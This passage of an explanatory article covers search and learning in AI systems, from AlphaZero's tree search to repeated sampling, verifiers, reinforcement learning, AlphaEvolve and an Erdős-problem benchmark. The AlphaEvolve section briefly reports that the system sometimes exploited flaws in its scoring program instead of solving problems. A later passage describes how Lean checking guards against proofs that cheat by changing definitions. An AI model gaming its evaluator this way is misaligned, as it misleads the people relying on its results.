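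| Move | Prior | Times tried | Average result | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 18 | 0.10 | 0.158 | 0.258 |
| B | 0.30 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.214 | 0.264 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The next simulation tries B. If it reaches a position that the network values at −0.30, B's average falls to 0 and its score to 0.19, so the program goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

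The results of the search also train the network. After each game, the training program adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small term that stops its internal settings from growing too large. The first part compares the predicted result *v* with the actual result *z*. The second compares the prior *p*(*a*) of each move with *π*(*a*), the share of simulations that tried it. In the table, A received 72% of the simulations, so training pushes its prior up from 60%, and C's prior drops from 10% towards 4%. The next search then starts from better priors.

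A low prior can keep a good move out of the search for a long time. Suppose a fourth move is the best, but its prior is 0.001, and the program counts the average result of an untried move as 0. If A's average stays at 0.10, the program will run about 11,000 simulations before trying the fourth move. With a prior of one in a million, it would run about ten billion, which would take 35 hours at AlphaZero's speed in chess. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors so that it sometimes explores moves it would otherwise ignore.

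### Fewer positions, more work on each

In a 2017 chess match, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, examined 70 million. With a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72. Critics objected that the fixed time per move and limited memory had handicapped Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a 1,000-game match with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six, examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

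AlphaZero examined a thousand times fewer positions than Stockfish but had far more computation available for each one. It ran on four of Google's specialised processors, each capable of up to 92 trillion simple operations a second, which together allowed about six billion operations per position. Stockfish's 44 ordinary processor cores had only about two thousand clock cycles per position.

Later programs combined learned evaluation with fast alpha-beta search. In 2020 Stockfish's developers kept its search but added a small neural network to evaluate positions, designed to need only a little recalculation after each move. Stockfish then returned to the top of computer chess, which suggests that learned evaluation mattered more than AlphaZero's particular way of searching.

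### Playing without looking ahead

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess program that does not search. They trained a network of 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict how likely each legal move is to win, and the program plays the move with the highest predicted chance. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only about 2300 against other programs.

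The network learned from 15 billion Stockfish evaluations that took about 50 milliseconds each, or about 24 years of processor time in total. It can play without searching because Stockfish had already searched. Some look-ahead may also take place inside such networks. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the chess network Leela and could predict the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy from its internal activity on a set of difficult positions. "Without search" means that no separate procedure builds a tree of positions, but a network may still have learned to consider future moves.

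### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into programs had repeatedly helped researchers at first, but that they had then lost to search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power. His examples included Deep Blue's victory and self-taught Go programs. The lesson was bitter because it made much of the researchers' careful work look unnecessary.

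The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people still supply a lot of knowledge, such as when they design a network's structure or collect its data. Another reply is that Sutton is right about computing power but that search and learning are not interchangeable. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, explain the difference through rewards. When a program learns, a reward changes its internal settings and so affects how it handles later problems, whereas in search a reward guides its work on the current problem without changing the program.

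Training and search can still replace each other, within limits. Andy Jones found in 2021, for the board game Hex, that ten times as much computing during training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play. This worked only until the program was searching a single position. It also depends on future problems resembling past ones, because a learned prior helps little with a position unlike any in training, and the program then has to search.

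### 10^500 texts

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens (about one paragraph). All the operations the universe could have performed so far would only be enough to list the possible texts of 24 tokens.

Without going through this list, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each step amounted to a choice among three equally likely tokens, all the probability would fall on 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, texts. That is the number of protein shapes in the usual version of Levinthal's paradox, but only one in 10^452 of the possible texts.

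A language model gives almost every text a probability above zero, but a text can still be too unlikely to appear in practice. Suppose a company generates 10^15 texts of 100 tokens. A particular text will probably appear only if its probability is at least about 10^-15, which requires a geometric mean of about 0.71 per token. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some texts impossible to generate.

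However, a mathematician who wants a proof can use any wording of the argument. There may be thousands, and the chance of getting the argument is the sum of their probabilities. But if they all depend on one idea that the model proposes once in a million attempts, the model will need a million attempts on average, even if the other steps are easy.

McDaid and McDaid (2025) used much simpler probabilities to narrow the search for programs. In *Instruction and Solution Probabilities as Heuristics for Inductive Programming*, they counted how often each instruction occurs in 15.7 million lines of Python code. They then multiplied the probabilities of each new program's instructions and discarded the program if the product was lower than for any human-written program of the same length. They also limited each search to sets of ten instructions that occur together in real code. For programs of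 40 instructions, the two measures together shrank the search space by about 80 orders of magnitude.

Limits calculated from 5% of the sample admitted 99% of the remaining programs in most cases, so they were loose enough for ordinary code. But the study covered only programs with at most ten different instructions, and the search would miss a correct program unlike anything people write. McDaid and McDaid work for the company that sells the system, so independent tests would be useful.

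### Trying again and checking

A user who doubts a model's first answer can have it try again. For a single problem, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of passing, pass@*k* is 1% for one attempt, 63% for a hundred and 99.996% for a thousand. Researchers estimate it by making at least *k* attempts, counting how many pass, and calculating how often a random selection of *k* of them would include a success. If 3 of 10 attempts passed, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

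Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on real software faults in 2024. An open model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. The gain came from trying more candidates and running tests to identify those that worked, with no change to the model.

Without a reliable test, most of this gain disappears. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 answers, it accepts about 10 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 17% chance of being right. More attempts would not change that percentage. Brown's team likewise found that results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts when they chose among answers by majority vote or with a learned scorer.

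Tree search can save work by checking unfinished answers. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. If a checker identifies wrong steps immediately, the model can redo each step until it is right, which takes about 20 steps in all. But if the checker misses one in ten wrong steps, all ten accepted steps are right only 39% of the time.

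Wei and colleagues report that such methods often gain 10 to 40% over a single answer in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The searches typically run 16 to 128 simulations. Researchers must decide how much text counts as one step. Shorter steps give more precise feedback but create more branches.

### Does reinforcement learning widen the search?

Companies also train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful ones. This kind of *reinforcement learning* makes the model's first answer more likely to be correct. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems that it previously could not solve even in many attempts.

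In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the *base* models they came from. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue's team concluded that training had mostly made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce, but had also made it abandon some others.

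A made-up test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The trained model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Trained model, average | Base model, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 16% |
| 10 | 50% | 53% |
| 100 | 50% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 100% |

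One objection is that a model with many attempts may guess the right answer by luck. Many of these studies use problems from the American AIME competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses per problem, someone would get about 64% of the problems right. Yue's team checked some of the base models' successes by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the problems they examined. Xumeng Wen and colleagues instead counted an attempt only if another language model judged both the reasoning and the answer correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems for up to 1,024 attempts, though the judging model may have made mistakes.

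Another objection is that the training was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, compared with a few hundred in many earlier experiments, on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Its first-attempt score on the logic puzzles rose by 55 percentage points. It also solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics problems where it was already strong, longer training narrowed the range of solutions, as Yue's team had found.

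The results are therefore compatible. Training seems to narrow the search where the base model already has good solutions, and it can widen the search on unfamiliar tasks if it continues for long enough. The claim that a trained model can do something its base model "cannot" must also specify a limit on the number of attempts. If no token has zero probability, even a program that picks tokens at random will eventually produce every proof. Raising the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in a hundred doesn't add to the texts a model could produce, but it cuts the average number of attempts needed from a billion to a hundred, which makes the solution practical to find.

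The question remained open for the strongest models in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their leading systems, so outsiders can't repeat Yue's comparison on them. Those systems have produced new proofs through a combination of training, tools and long attempts, so the proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Twenty-five models and two metaphors

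The formula for pass@*k* assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If a model keeps producing the same idea, a hundred attempts may explore little more than one would. Using several different models may add less variety than expected, because their ideas are often similar too.

Liwei Jiang and colleagues measured this in 2025 in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave models open-ended requests from real users, turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, as Srinivasan's team had done with people's ideas, and compared the lists. In 79% of cases, repeated answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the answers fell into two groups, one comparing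 time to a river and the other to a weaver.

The metaphors are clearer evidence than the average similarity scores, because all the answers to one request share a topic, which raises the scores. Likely causes include similar training data and the common practice of rewarding answers that most people like. People's first ideas are also alike, but their later ones vary more. A model that starts over with each attempt draws from the same probabilities every time, unless someone changes the request or shows it the earlier answers.

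### Models that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, shows language models its earlier results. It starts with a working program and uses the models to propose changes. An evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. This resembles Maynard Smith's word game, except that the mutations come from a model that has learned what useful code looks like.

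AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, and it works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for four-by-four grids. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It needed thousands of proposals from language models, while an earlier DeepMind system had needed millions.

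The method depends on a good scoring program. Mathematicians who later used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems found that it sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. The method also needs candidates that a program can score, such as an arrangement of points or a faster algorithm, whereas most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

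Proof checkers such as Lean provide an evaluator for general statements. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, used Lean to measure how often AI systems solve important open problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem to produce a complete proof or disproof, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

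A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 for one and $247 for the other. It took about 15 hours on each. Four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the whole run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. They argue that calculating the cost per solution requires counting the failures, which companies rarely publish. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported similarly low success rates, of only 1 to 2%, in a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems of all kinds.

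Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with varying set-ups and larger budgets.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The five solutions cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would have been spread over about a dozen problems instead of five. The chance of success therefore varies greatly between problems, and a few failures are a sign that more attempts of the same kind may be wasted. Repeated attempts did produce some variety. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three different arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also used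 three.

These results may understate the models' mathematical ability, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. An AI proof that settled another Erdős problem was 18 pages long, but its Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known result missing from Lean's library. But checking proofs in Lean makes cheating difficult, because the checker rejects a submission that changes a definition to make the conjecture trivial, and it runs on a separate system that the model can't alter.

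Some of the other problems could still be solved, despite the low success rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Without knowing how many attempts failed and how much computing the release used, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from better proposals and how much from a larger search.

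### Is discovery always brute-force search?

The physicist Andrzej Odrzywołek thinks search deserves more credit than it gets. In *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026), he wrote of genuinely new knowledge that "it is always brute-force search in disguise". A student who solves an equation by trying one number after another looks foolish because she should use an algorithm, but he argues that someone had to find that algorithm, and that one could find algorithms by listing them too. He thinks explanations usually come after the discovery.

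Odrzywołek has some good examples of successful brute-force searches. In the 1960s Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved a conjecture of Euler's with a computer search that found 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. There are fewer than 19 million ways to choose four whole numbers up to 144, so a modern computer can check them all almost instantly. Odrzywołek also used enumeration to find his own operator, e^*x* − ln *y*, which can generate all the functions on a scientific calculator when combined with the number 1. He believes that brute force could have refuted several famous conjectures years ago if anyone had tried hard enough.

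But his own work also shows how quickly enumeration runs out. By his account, his programme of large searches produced only known results for a decade. The same paper contains a formula that he says is far beyond the reach of direct enumeration. It starts from the function *F*(*z*) = e^*z* + ln *z* and recovers e^*z* from it:

1. *F*(3*z*) − *F*(*z*) − ln 3 equals e^(3*z*) − e^*z*, because the logarithms cancel.
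2. In the same way, *F*(2*z*) − *F*(*z*) − ln 2 equals e^(2*z*) − e^*z*.
3. Writing *x* for e^*z*, the first divided by the second is (*x*³ − *x*)/(*x*² − *x*) = *x* + 1. Subtracting 1 leaves e^*z*.

The formula takes 23 symbols. With only ten symbols to choose from, there would be 10^23 strings of that length. Odrzywołek's graphics processor can test about 4.3 billion numbers in an equation in ten milliseconds, and testing every string at that speed would take over 7,000 years. Someone who sees that the logarithms should cancel can find the formula in an afternoon.

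Some conjectures cannot be disproved by a finite list of examples. Erdős's problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7. He conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. In this example, the largest number is 7/16 of 2^4. A search could keep finding sets with smaller fractions, but no finite number of them would show that the fraction can get arbitrarily close to zero. Astra's disproof shows this with a general construction from linear algebra, without determining how large *n* has to be.

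A computer would still have to be selective if it listed proofs instead of sets, as Odrzywołek might reply, because the number of provable statements grows so fast with depth. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore require any system for mathematical discovery to select the few results worth reporting and to give reasons for its choice. Training is not an exhaustive search either, since even a large training run could list only the texts that are five tokens long.

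If "brute force" means trying candidates without any preference, the claim is false for most discoveries. If it means only that discoverers try things and discard what fails, the claim is close to Newell and Simon's account of problem solving and probably true. The dispute is then about where the preferences come from. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, that model solved problem 1196 in about 80 minutes with a technique that people working on the problem had overlooked for years. The mathematician Terence Tao said the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between two areas of mathematics. The model made this connection after learning about both areas from human texts.
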